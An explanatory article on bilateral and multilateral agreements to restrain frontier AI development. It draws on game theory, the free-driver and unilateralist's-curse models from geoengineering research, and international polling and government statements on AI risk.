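# Bilateral and structured multilateral agreements to restrain risky AI development

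## What does an agreement to restrain AI have to do?

In an agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI), states promise one another to limit how far, how fast or in what way they and their companies develop the technology. Such agreements usually cover frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. An agreement can be bilateral, between two powers, or multilateral, with three or more accepting a single deal under common rules. Many states can also build up a web of separate deals. Any of these agreements is structured if its rules fix in advance who may make offers, what they may offer and how the parties share any payments.

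People who propose restraint worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, wars that begin because AI has weakened deterrence, and above all loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that broad limits would also mean giving up benefits, and that most proposals therefore plan for the agreement to end at some point.

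### What states could limit

The most common proposal is a cap on the computation used in training, the process in which a developer fits a model to large amounts of data. Analysts measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. The upper limit is strict, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times as much. Computation is convenient to cap because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to find.

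Finke notes that a cap on computation would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers can train below the limit. Scher and colleagues accept this, so they would also restrict some research into algorithms, although such research is harder to define and much harder to observe than a data center.

States could instead forbid a capability, such as the ability to automate AI research, however little computation it took to reach. This targets the danger more directly, but it requires testing for the capability, and a test may come too late if the system already has it. States could also regulate the pace of development, for instance with a cap that they raise in steps as agreed conditions are met, the arrangement Finke studies. Or they could regulate deployment, meaning the release and use of finished systems. *International Institutions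 for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions risk assessments before release, safeguards against misuse and theft, and monitoring afterwards. Rules on deployment alone leave the developer in possession of the system, so they offer little protection if the danger arises during training or internal use.

### Why one country's risk reaches others

Ho and colleagues argue that advanced AI creates negative externalities on a global scale, meaning harms to people who had no part in the decisions that caused them. A malicious user in one country can use a model from another to design chemical weapons or attack infrastructure, and an accident in a high-stakes setting can have consequences far from where it began. They conclude that a country's regulation may fail to manage the risks even within its own borders, because AI systems from other jurisdictions will still affect it.

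Safety from such events is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. Whiteside (2009), in a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the textbook example of a lighthouse, which warns every ship that passes. A catastrophe caused by one country's AI system would be a public bad, a harm that falls on everyone once anyone produces it, and restraint provides a public good by preventing it. But the state that develops frontier AI can keep most of the profits and military advantages, while everyone shares the danger.

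### Two games

This problem has two versions in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states can each hold back or race. The numbers below are illustrative rankings of the outcomes for each state, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's rank first.

| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
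| A holds back, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, State A does better by racing whatever State B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B. Mutual racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both states would prefer mutual restraint. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each state would still gain by breaking it. The agreement has to change the payoffs by penalizing racing or rewarding restraint.

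In the coordination game, each state's best result is mutual restraint, and racing past a restrained rival is only second-best, perhaps because its leaders think racing is too dangerous. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, because a state that holds back alone gets its worst result. Each government lacks confidence that the other will hold back, and a treaty can provide it.

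Whether AI development resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends largely on what governments believe. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which states hesitate to spend on safety because they fear that rivals will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. A government convinced that racing would probably end in disaster for itself faces something closer to a coordination game.

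*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) works out when fear of disaster is enough to turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. It starts from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players each received €40 and could pay into a common pot over ten rounds, without communicating. If the pot reached €120, all of them kept what they had left. If it fell short, each lost the remainder with probability 0.9. It is an equilibrium for everyone to pay nothing, which leaves each player with €4 on average, and another for everyone to pay €20, which leaves each with a certain €20. Five of the ten groups missed the target, which Barrett attributes mainly to the ban on communication.

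He argues that the players should succeed with a treaty. If one of the six left, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them. The outsider could then either pay the missing €36 or accept a nine-in-ten chance of losing everything, and both options are worth €4 to it. It would keep €20 by staying, so it has no reason to leave.

This result holds only if everyone knows where the threshold lies. If its position is uncertain in Barrett's model, a little more effort changes the odds of catastrophe only slightly, so coordination normally collapses and countries again face something like the prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. Barrett wrote about the climate, but the point also applies well to AI because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities.

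Tables with two players and two choices also leave out the range of possible agreements and the effect of repeated dealings. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal's *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) observes that states usually have many possible cooperative outcomes to choose from, each dividing the gains differently, so they can agree on the need to cooperate and still fail to agree on terms. It also notes that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats today can expect to suffer for it later. The paper excludes from this argument crises in which the immediate stakes outweigh the future, and a contest for a decisive lead in AI might be one.

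### Kinds of global public good

Global public goods differ in how much cooperation they need. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts them by whose effort supplies them. A single best effort good, such as asteroid defence, requires only one capable country or coalition, and a country able to deflect an asteroid would probably want to do so anyway. A weakest link good depends on whoever does least. Polio, for example, threatens every country as long as it survives in one. An aggregate effort good depends on the total effort, so small defectors hardly matter. Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of the book that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate significantly.

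Barrett's two remaining categories concern rules of conduct. Coordination goods, such as common standards for oil tankers, require states to do the same thing, and enforcement is easy once enough of them take part. Mutual restraint goods, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and bans on nuclear tests, require states to refrain from doing something, and enforcement is hard. Both treaties and norms can supply such goods. AI Impacts (2016), a research project that applied Barrett's scheme to AI, notes that a taboo has helped to prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945. It suggests that a similar taboo could develop around superintelligence if the powers understood its effects equally well.

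AI safety spans several of these kinds. Blomquist and colleagues say a single best effort could supply a breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. They class shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort problem and basic monitoring in every jurisdiction as a weakest link problem. Restraint on frontier development looks most like mutual restraint, because everyone's protection depends on no capable state going ahead. It also partly resembles a weakest link problem, except that a state without the chips and engineers to build a frontier system cannot do much damage by staying out.

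How much one capable outsider matters depends partly on how long it would take to catch up. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely take a couple of years to reach the same point. Finke considers an outsider that already has enough chips and is starting to build a data centre to run them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. These rough figures measure the time to reach the present frontier, which may be far from the point of danger. Still, they suggest that an agreement must cover, or otherwise contain, every state that could reach the frontier while the agreement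 is in force.

Barrett's scheme fits AI less well in two respects. Barrett lists mutual restraint as needing no financing or cost sharing, which is plausible for a ban on nuclear tests but doubtful for a technology from which states expect large economic gains. Barrett also assumes that restraint benefits everyone. Anomaly objects to Barrett's treatment of bans on cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods, arguing that the concept should cover only outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial. A government that sees little danger in AI will not regard a cap on training as a benefit. Such disagreement makes free driving possible, in which the party that wants the most of a shared activity sets its level for everyone because it can act alone and cheaply.

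### The number of parties and the structure of the bargaining

Discussions of whether an AI agreement should be bilateral or multilateral tend to run together how many parties there are and how tightly the rules shape their bargaining. These can vary independently. Koremenos and colleagues list membership as only one of five dimensions on which international institutions differ, the others being the scope of issues, the centralisation of tasks, the rules for control and the flexibility of the arrangement. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, varied number and structure separately in a laboratory game. Hypothetical AI deals can illustrate the four combinations:

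| | Open bargaining | Structured bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | The United States and China may each propose any limit in return for anything. | One of the two may offer either of two fixed sums for either of two training caps; the other can only accept or refuse. |
| Many parties | Each of thirty states may offer any other state any payment for any kind of restraint. | A bloc of cautious states offers a fixed sum to all frontier developers, who split it equally if every one of them holds back. |

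Real regimes come close to some of these. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes the rules on foreign investment as consisting primarily of bilateral agreements. Many states therefore take part, and nearly every deal can be different. In climate talks, by contrast, small island states and other groups with similar interests find common ground among themselves before negotiating with the rest, which gives the bargaining some structure despite the many parties.

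"Bilateral" can describe two different situations, one in which two powers bargain alone and one in which many states make deals in pairs. When only two parties exist, one deal covers everyone the activity affects. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 15 for six states and, as Thompson and Verdier calculate, 4,950 for a hundred. A single leading state could deal with each of the others through only 99 agreements, but a larger difficulty would remain. The benefit to one state of paying another to hold back depends on what all the others do, and third states enjoy the lower risk without paying. Koremenos and colleagues argue that some problems, such as providing public goods, should not be broken up into bilateral dealings because success requires joint action by all.

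Bilateral deals can still be parts of a wider agreement. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier calls bilateralism an efficient component of multilateralism rather than its opposite. The nuclear regime combines a treaty open to many states with security guarantees to particular allies, mostly given by the United States.

An agreement between the United States and China would also be a mixed case, because it would have two signatories while other states could eventually train their own frontier models. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this by making the two powers the initial members of a governing council and seeking the membership of every other country.

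## Why might the most willing developer set the risk for everyone?

If governments disagree about how much AI development is safe and nothing binds them to a compromise, the most willing developer may set the risk for everyone, a problem called free driving. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) analyzes this problem for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere.

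### Free riding and free driving

Climate policy has a free-rider problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and the benefit reaches everyone, so each country would like the others to pay, and together they cut too little. Geoengineering reverses this problem. Weitzman cites a rough estimate that offsetting the warming projected for this century would cost $8 billion a year, which even a country with a medium-sized economy could pay alone. But countries would not all want the same amount of cooling. A country with failing harvests might want strong cooling at once, while others fear damage to the ozone layer or to their own rainfall.

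Weitzman calls such an activity a "gob", because it is a good for some and a bad for others. In the model, each country has an ideal point, the total level of the activity it likes best, and is worse off with either more or less. Producing more costs nothing, and no country can undo what another has done. Any country that finds the total too low will therefore add to it, until the total reaches the highest ideal point. Only the country with that ideal point, the "dominant free driver", gets the level it wants. This result depends on the assumption that countries cannot undo the activity. Weitzman notes that if they could do so freely, the model would have no definite outcome.

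### Six parties and one total

Later experiments put numbers on the idea by giving each party this payoff:

150 − 4g − 10|G − G*|

Here 150 is the amount a party starts each round with, g is its own effort, G is the total effort of all parties, and G* is the party's ideal point. The vertical bars mean the size of the gap, whether the total is above or below the ideal point. A party therefore loses 4 for each unit it produces and 10 for each unit by which the total misses its ideal point.

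Suppose six parties have ideal points of 2, 2, 6, 6, 10 and 10. While the total is below 10, a party with an ideal point of 10 gains 10 from one more unit and loses only 4 by producing it, so it keeps producing. It stops at 10, because it would lose 4 by producing another unit and push the total past its ideal point. The other four produce nothing, since the total is already above their ideal points. The two high parties can split the ten units any way they like, but the total always settles at 10.

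The group would do better at a total of 6 than at 10. The six parties start with 900 between them. At 10, effort costs 40, the two parties that prefer 2 miss their ideal by 8 each, and the two that prefer 6 miss theirs by 4 each. Those gaps cost 240, leaving 620. At 6, effort costs 24 and four parties miss their ideal by 4 each, which costs 160 and leaves 716. If the two parties that prefer 10 pay for all the effort in both cases, they gain 64 between them by going from 6 to 10, while the other four lose 160. The four could therefore afford to pay them to stop at 6, and Ghidoni and colleagues tested this possibility. Free driving is still better for this group than no activity at all, which would leave it with 540.

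The same formula produces free riding if the cost of effort is high. If each unit cost 12 instead of 4, the best total would still be 6, but no party would provide a unit that is worth only 10 to it, so the total would be 0. Whether the group gets too much or too little depends on how the cost of acting compares with what the most eager party gains from it.

### A binding vote

Weitzman proposes replacing unilateral choice with a vote that binds every country. The share of votes required depends on how much worse it is to do too much of the activity than too little. Suppose each unit of excess harms a person by λ and each unit of shortfall harms them by 1 − λ, with λ above one half because excess is worse. Let F be the share of people who already have as much as they want. One more unit harms them by λF in total and helps the rest by (1 − λ)(1 − F). The help outweighs the harm exactly when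 1 − F, the share who want more, is greater than λ. Requiring a share λ of the votes for any increase, and only 1 − λ for any cut, therefore leads to the level that is best for the group.

Weitzman suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much geoengineering is three times as bad as too little. Under that assumption, increasing geoengineering would need 75% of the votes and cutting it only 25%. Countries would vote in a general assembly, with votes weighted by a measure such as population. An executive would carry out the decisions and penalize violations, and a court would settle disputes.

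If each of the six parties above had one vote, a simple majority would take the total to 6, since four parties would support going that far and only two would go further. Under the three-quarters rule the total would stay at 2, because four votes out of six are not enough to raise it. The simple majority is the right rule for these parties because they lose as much from too little as from too much, while the stricter rule suits a group that has more to fear from excess. The proof also assumes that everyone weighs the two mistakes in the same way and that losses grow linearly, which Weitzman concedes is very restrictive.

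It is harder to explain why a free driver would agree to vote at all. In the six-party game, a party with an ideal point of 10 earns 130 under free driving if it splits the effort equally with its twin. At a total of 6 it could earn at most 110, even if others made all the effort. Weitzman admits that he has no good answer to why countries would accept such a limit on their sovereignty, and that binding international votes have very few precedents. The modest argument for the proposal is that free driving may be slightly easier to govern than free riding, because countries that cut emissions must first agree on who pays what, whereas a vote on a nearly free activity can skip that step.

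### The laboratory test

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested whether people free drive when they can. They recruited 144 students in Bologna and put them in teams of two, partly because countries also choose collectively. The instructions called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate. Each team kept the same ideal point throughout, playing ten rounds against one other team and then fifteen in a group of six teams with the ideal points used above. Teammates could discuss their choice with each other but not with other teams.

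In the six groups that played the basic game, the average total was 9.8, close to the predicted 10. The total fell outside the range from 2 to 10 in 22% of cases. Teams with an ideal point of 10 made 86% of the effort, and in 37% of cases the two of them split it exactly. The groups earned 82% of the best possible sum, slightly less than the predicted 87%. Six groups are a small sample, but the average total was far from 6, which would have been best for the groups.

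Free driving was just as clear with only two teams. The team with the higher ideal point made 91% of the effort, and the total came close to what it wanted. Reducing the number of parties therefore does not remove the problem, but it does change who bears the loss. Between two parties' ideal points, each extra unit gives one side 10 and takes 10 from the other, so the pair loses only the 4 spent on effort. In the group of six, as the total rises from 6 to 10, four parties lose from each extra unit and only two gain.

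### When the others can push back

Abatayo and colleagues had another six groups play a version in which teams could counteract each other. Teams could now choose any effort from −15 to 15, with negative effort lowering the total at the same cost of 4 per unit. In theory, the high teams should choose 15, the low teams should choose −15, and the middle teams should bring the total to exactly 6. The group would then reach its best total but waste a lot of effort. The table shows average payoffs per round. The theoretical columns assume that teams with the same ideal point share any effort equally, and that the middle teams supply the 6 units in the best case.

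| Ideal point | Best for the group | Free driving, in theory | Free driving, observed | Counteraction, in theory | Counteraction, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 33 |
| 6 | 138 | 110 | 109 | 138 | 67 |
| 10 | 110 | 130 | 115 | 50 | 23 |
| Group's share of the best sum | 100% | 87% | 82% | 66% | 34% |

The average total was 5.97, almost the predicted 6, but the total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases. It was zero or less in about 23% and 15 or more in about 16%. The groups lost 44% of the best possible sum to these swings, twice as much as they lost to the effort that teams wasted in opposing each other. Abatayo and colleagues think that some teams held back to avoid an escalation, which made it hard for the rest to predict the total. The swings shrank as the teams gained experience but never disappeared. With only two teams, the swings were much smaller and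 the loss was about 8%.

So the power to push back ended free driving but left every type of team poorer, including those it should have protected. The teams, however, had no way to communicate or make a deal. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) argues that the prospect of such waste gives countries a strong reason to cooperate, and criticizes Weitzman for leaving out counteraction and sanctions. It models two countries that dislike both the wrong temperature and the risk from geoengineering itself. In one example, the first wants two degrees of cooling and the second wants one degree of warming. Acting alone, the first cools by 5/3 of a degree and the second warms by 4/3, for a net cooling of 1/3. An agreement could have produced the same result with a ninth of the geoengineering.

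In Lehmann's model, an agreement is also less stable if both countries think the technology is very risky. The threat of returning to wasteful opposition holds the agreement together, and that threat is weaker when both countries would use less of the technology even without an agreement.

### The unilateralist's curse

In Weitzman's model the parties want different things, but the activity can also go too far when all the parties want the same thing and some of them misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet and concerned only with the common good. Nineteen conclude that doing so would cause more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

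The mathematics resembles that of an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Each of N agents estimates the true value of an initiative with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The probability that someone acts is then about one half with four agents and about 97% with twenty, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

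Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents share their evidence, or that each demand a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, because its own decision matters only if all the others decide against acting. The agents can also hold a majority vote and defer to the result, but this remedy faces Weitzman's difficulty again. In one of the paper's examples, five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project, and the fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation from the vote, which would be fairer to the other four and might encourage compliance, although it would not stop the project.

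National laws are not enough either, because the country that judges the initiative most favourably is the most likely to permit it. The curse can also work in reverse when a treaty takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it, because a single government that underestimates the treaty's value can block it.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI. It argues that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. If that developer fails to give a superintelligent system the goals it intended, the result could be catastrophic for everyone. The paper also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work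 as well as people) in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Weitzman's model and the Bologna experiment were not about AI, so applying free driving to AI is an inference. A government's ideal point would be the pace of development, or the level of capability, that it likes best. A cautious government loses when others go faster than its ideal because it bears part of the risk. An eager one loses when development is slower than its ideal because it misses new medicines, profits or military power.

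Some of the free-driver model's assumptions fit AI development well. A developer can act without other countries' consent, and those countries may be unable to reverse what it does, especially once it has published an AI model that anyone can copy. Frontier AI is expensive to develop, but the six-party game shows that free driving requires only that the activity be worth more to the driver than it costs. A developer that expects large profits easily meets that condition.

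Other assumptions in the game fit AI badly. Capability does not add up across countries as units of effort do, and the danger may come from a single system. Losses from a catastrophe would not grow linearly. The free driver in the game is also content with the outcome, whereas loss of control would harm the country that caused it too. A government that goes ahead must therefore think the risk is small or worth taking, and if it has underestimated the risk, its case looks more like the unilateralist's curse. Governments' decisions are likely to reflect both their preferences and mistaken estimates. The difference matters for an agreement because shared tests and evidence can correct a mistaken estimate but will not change what a government wants. Other governments would have to offer it something or threaten it to do that. The game also treats each country's ideal point as fixed, although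 a government may want to go fast only because it fears that a rival will.

In AI, counteraction could mean cyberattacks on a rival's developers or strikes on its data centres. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might fail, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over seemingly harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. But they think either country might take that risk if the other's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. The students in Bologna lost a few euros by opposing one another, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how governments would act with far more at stake.

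A vote like Weitzman's would meet even stronger resistance in AI. If votes followed population, the United States would have about 4% of them, and the result would bind its leading industry. His point that a vote avoids arguments over money is also weaker for AI, because a country that slows down gives up income and could ask others to replace it.

Free driving also requires the most willing party to be able to act. By Weitzman's figures, dozens of countries could afford geoengineering, but in frontier AI the preferences of the United States, China, and the few states that could catch up with them matter most.

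## How far do countries disagree about AI risk?

Free driving can occur only if the parties want different amounts of the shared activity. Two governments might want different amounts of AI development because they differ in their estimates of the danger, the value they put on the benefits, their fear of a rival's lead, or their position in the race. For example, a country that is behind may object to a limit that would keep it there, however dangerous it thinks AI is.

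The level of AI development a government asks for does not show whether it disagrees with others about the danger or about the value of the benefits. Suppose a government gains *b* from each unit of development and expects harm of *cx*<sup>2</sup>/2 when development reaches level *x*, so that each unit adds more harm than the last. Its ideal point is then *b*/*c*. A government with *b* = 10 and *c* = 1 has an ideal point of 10. A more cautious government with an ideal point of 2 might value the benefits just as highly but think AI five times as dangerous (*c* = 5), or it might see the same danger but value the benefits only a fifth as much (*b* = 2).

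If new evidence then persuaded everyone that *c* is 2, governments that had disagreed about danger would both want a level of 5. Those that disagreed about benefits would remain divided, with one wanting 5 and the other 1. Fear of a rival raises *b* only while the rival keeps advancing, so that increase would disappear if the rival credibly stopped.

### Attitudes to AI in daily life

Most international surveys ask about AI in daily life rather than about catastrophe. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results of a survey that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 25 countries in spring 2025. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The medians across the countries were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited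 and 42% equally both. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

Pew did not poll in China, but the polling company Ipsos and others have. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely than others to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Overall, people worldwide have also become somewhat more hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos data to show that the share who thought the benefits outweigh the drawbacks rose in many of 30 countries between 2022 and 2025.

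China and the United States differ widely on most of these measures. The figures in the table come from two articles that draw on several polls: *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, by Qian, and *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian retelling of a CNN report.

| Share of respondents who | Poll | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| see AI as more beneficial than harmful | AI Index 2026 | over 85% | under 45% |
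| find AI products and services exciting | Ipsos, 2026 | 83% | 33% |
| would trust AI output and share information with AI at work | KPMG and Australian academics, 2025 | 73% | 52% |
| intentionally use AI | KPMG and Australian academics, 2025 | 88% | 48% |
| use AI at least once a week | Morgan Stanley | 80% | 54% |
| trust their own government to do what is right | Edelman | 86% | 39% |

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in emerging economies are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Pew found that people who have less education or go online less often are particularly likely to be mainly concerned about AI. A sample that misses many of them will understate concern.

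Enthusiasm is also an uncertain guide to what people expect. Qian traces Chinese attitudes to the reforms of the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in state enterprises had lost their jobs. In Qian's account, people learned to see adapting as the only permissible response to upheaval, so apparent enthusiasm may conceal fear. The high trust in government suggests another explanation, that people see the danger but expect the state to deal with it. One Beijing student told CNN that the government was "absolutely capable" of managing the risks. But people in a one-party state may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

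### Estimates of the danger

No published poll appears to have put the same question about superintelligence to the public in both China and the United States. The nearest comparison comes from older polls about a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Survey*, a study of elite Chinese students posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Chinese poll in which 27.4% supported such a pause. In the United States, support was 58–61% in YouGov's polling and 51% in a Rethink Priorities poll with slightly different wording. The 1,028 students surveyed, at Tsinghua and Peking universities, also leaned against a pause, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*.

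These results suggest that Americans were more willing to stop AI development, but they date from 2023 and 2024, and students at two elite universities are not a representative sample of the Chinese public. People may also oppose a pause because they hope for large benefits from AI, even if they think it is dangerous.

American estimates of the danger are high. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though concern about people using AI to harm others was greater. An earlier poll of 2,000 adults, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that two thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns to restrict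 superhuman AI, but its result is close to those of pollsters with no stake in the issue.

Expert opinion gives governments little reason to settle on one estimate of AI risk, and could support treating AI as an emergency or as one serious risk among several. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from many countries in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons. On average, they saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so it could fall far short of extinction. The paper also cites an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human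 extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

### What Washington and Beijing say

On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, US President Donald Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in the same speech he called AI almost entirely positive but said its negative side needed great care. The next day he announced that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump and notes that he gave no details.

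In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and added that whoever wins AI wins. He has mostly justified his refusal to slow down by pointing to the American lead. After meeting Xi in Washington that month, he said that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his reason for not wanting closer cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more willing to speak of shared risks. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he looks forward to exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, but warns that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

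Xi has spoken more openly about the danger. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control", and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to always keep AI under human control. But Beijing refuses to slow frontier development. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China sees calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

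American advocates of a slowdown have given China some grounds for suspicion. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. China's foreign ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI. A limit that kept countries in their current positions would suit the leading country much better than the one trying to catch up, even if both feared AI equally.

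Chinese institutions discuss the worst outcomes of AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Earlier that year, the state newspaper China Daily ran an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi, *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

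Neither text shows that extinction is the leadership's main concern. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart. That fear gives a government good reason to control chatbots and their users, but less reason to limit the training of new models.

### Europe, India and smaller states

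Outside the two leading powers, governments have tended to move away from caution. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" never appears in the 2025 AI statement from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Two years earlier, the group had produced a code of conduct that dealt mainly with risks. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a proposed AI liability law, while Britain kept delaying AI legislation and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

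France shows how a country's position in the AI race can change which rules it supports. It proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, ChatGPT was released and the French company Mistral raised €105 million. One of Mistral's founders, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of complying with the law "could kill Mistral". Public warnings about AI were multiplying in those months, so France is unlikely to have changed its position because it thought AI was less dangerous.

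Chatham House, a British think tank, gives similar reasons for the wider retreat. The EU fears an American backlash and lost growth, and the UK has sought American investment. Many developing countries have no frontier developers and depend on technology from the United States or China, so they care most about access to chips, data and models. Middle-sized powers worry that strict rules would cut off their access too. India's official guidelines on AI, published in November 2025, list "innovation over restraint" among their principles, which fits the low level of concern Pew found there.

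These states cannot yet be free drivers, but their ideal points still matter because the states could host data centres for a developer trying to escape a limit, and because a broad agreement would need their support.

### Where publics and governments part

The American public wants more caution than its government does. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Concern about the pace crosses party lines, but it is more common among Democrats (about three quarters) than Republicans (half).

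People answer poll questions about AI risk differently when the questions mention falling behind other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether the United States should slow down if it might lose its lead. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, most wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

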